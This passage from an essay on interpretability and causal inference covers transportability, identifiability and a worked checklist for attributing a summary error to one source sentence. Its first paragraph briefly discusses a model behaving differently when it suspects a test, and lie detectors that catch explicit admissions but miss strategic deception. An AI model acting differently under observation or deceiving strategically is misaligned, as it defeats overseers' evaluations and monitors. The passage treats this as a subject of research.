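Joshi and colleagues reply that success on one task supports a wider conclusion only if it rules out explanations that would work on that task but fail on others. Subtracting the direction from Sonnet 4.5 might have revealed how the model behaves when it does not suspect a test. It might also have directly made the model behave worse. Both possibilities are consistent with the 8% figure, but they predict different behaviour in real use. The DeepMind team calls ruling out such side effects a core difficulty. It also warns that a lie detector could do well on a benchmark by catching explicit admissions and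 still miss strategic deception.

Causal inference has a theory, called transportability, of when an effect measured in one setting applies in another. Suppose deleting a misleading sentence prevents an error in 60% of short articles and 10% of long ones. In a test set with equal numbers of each, the average effect is 35 percentage points. If 90% of the articles in real use are long, the effect is $0.1\times60+0.9\times10=15$ points. The general formula is

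$$\text{effect in the new setting}=\sum_z \text{effect}(z)\,P_{\text{new}}(z)$$

where $z$ is the type of article. The calculation is valid only if the effect for each type stays the same and no other relevant difference exists between the settings.

A company that can keep retesting a monitor on recent data may not need to know why it works. Ruling out rival explanations matters more when people rely on an explanation in conditions they cannot test beforehand. Identifiability does not guarantee that the explanation will hold in those conditions, because the assumptions behind it may fail, but researchers at least know which assumptions to check. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet tested whether their framework predicts failures.

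### A checklist for generated text

Applying these proposals to generated text raises two more questions: what happens to the words the model has already written, and how to treat the random draws. Nguyen's five choices for attribution address only the first. A full checklist also needs an error bound.

Take an invented case. An article says, "The bridge closed in March. The tunnel will reopen in May." A model's summary says that the bridge will reopen in May. ContextCite might point to the tunnel sentence as the source of the error, and the checklist then sets out what it would take to support that explanation:

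| Item | Entry for this case | Can current tools fill it in? |
|---|---|---|
| Target | The share of summaries that say, in any wording, that the bridge will reopen in May | Yes, with someone or something to judge the summaries |
| Held fixed | The instructions, the settings and the rest of the article, but not the earlier words of the summary | Yes |
| Sampling | 1,000 independent summaries of each version | Yes |
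| Interventions | Delete the tunnel sentence, change its month to June, or delete an unrelated sentence | Yes |
| Rivals excluded | Prior knowledge about the bridge, and a general effect of shortening the article | Yes for these two, only partly for rivals inside the network |
| Error bound | About 6 percentage points, with 95% confidence | Yes as a statistical guarantee, not as a useful deductive one |
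| Range of validity | This article, model version and settings | Yes, but a wider range requires more articles |

Suppose 420 of the 1,000 original summaries contain the error, compared with 60 of 1,000 when the tunnel sentence is deleted and 415 of 1,000 when an unrelated sentence is deleted instead. The tunnel sentence raises the error rate by 36 points. Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of $\sqrt{\ln(40)/1000}\approx0.06$, or 6 points, for this difference. If the judge could be wrong about up to 2% of the summaries of each version, the margin grows by 4 points.

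Changing the month is a more specific test. If 400 summaries now give June as the month the bridge will reopen and only 5 give May, the model is taking the date from the tunnel sentence, because prior knowledge about the bridge would not explain that change.

These percentages also give a lower bound on the chance that the summary that prompted the question would have avoided the error without the tunnel sentence. Of the 42% of summaries with the error, at most 6 percentage points could still have contained it without that sentence. So at least $(42-6)/42\approx86\%$ of the summaries with the error would have avoided it, before allowing for sampling and judging errors. This bound holds however the program turns probabilities into tokens. A more exact answer would require choosing one of the disputed treatments of the random draws.

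All these figures are total effects, because the model rewrites the whole summary each time. The direct effect, with the earlier words held fixed, could be quite different.

Extending the claim to other articles about two structures would require a sample of them. With one summary per version of each article, Hoeffding's inequality requires about 2,950 articles to estimate the average effect across the source they come from to within 5 points.

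The hardest entry to complete is the list of rival explanations for what happens inside the network. The model might attach the date to the bridge because the two sentences are adjacent, or because it represents the bridge and the tunnel as one structure. Both explanations fit all the results above. Moving the sentences apart would help distinguish them. Researchers could then use activation patching to find activations that carry the date to the wrong structure. But current methods cannot show that no other set of components would do the same, or prove how closely a circuit would match the model on untested articles.
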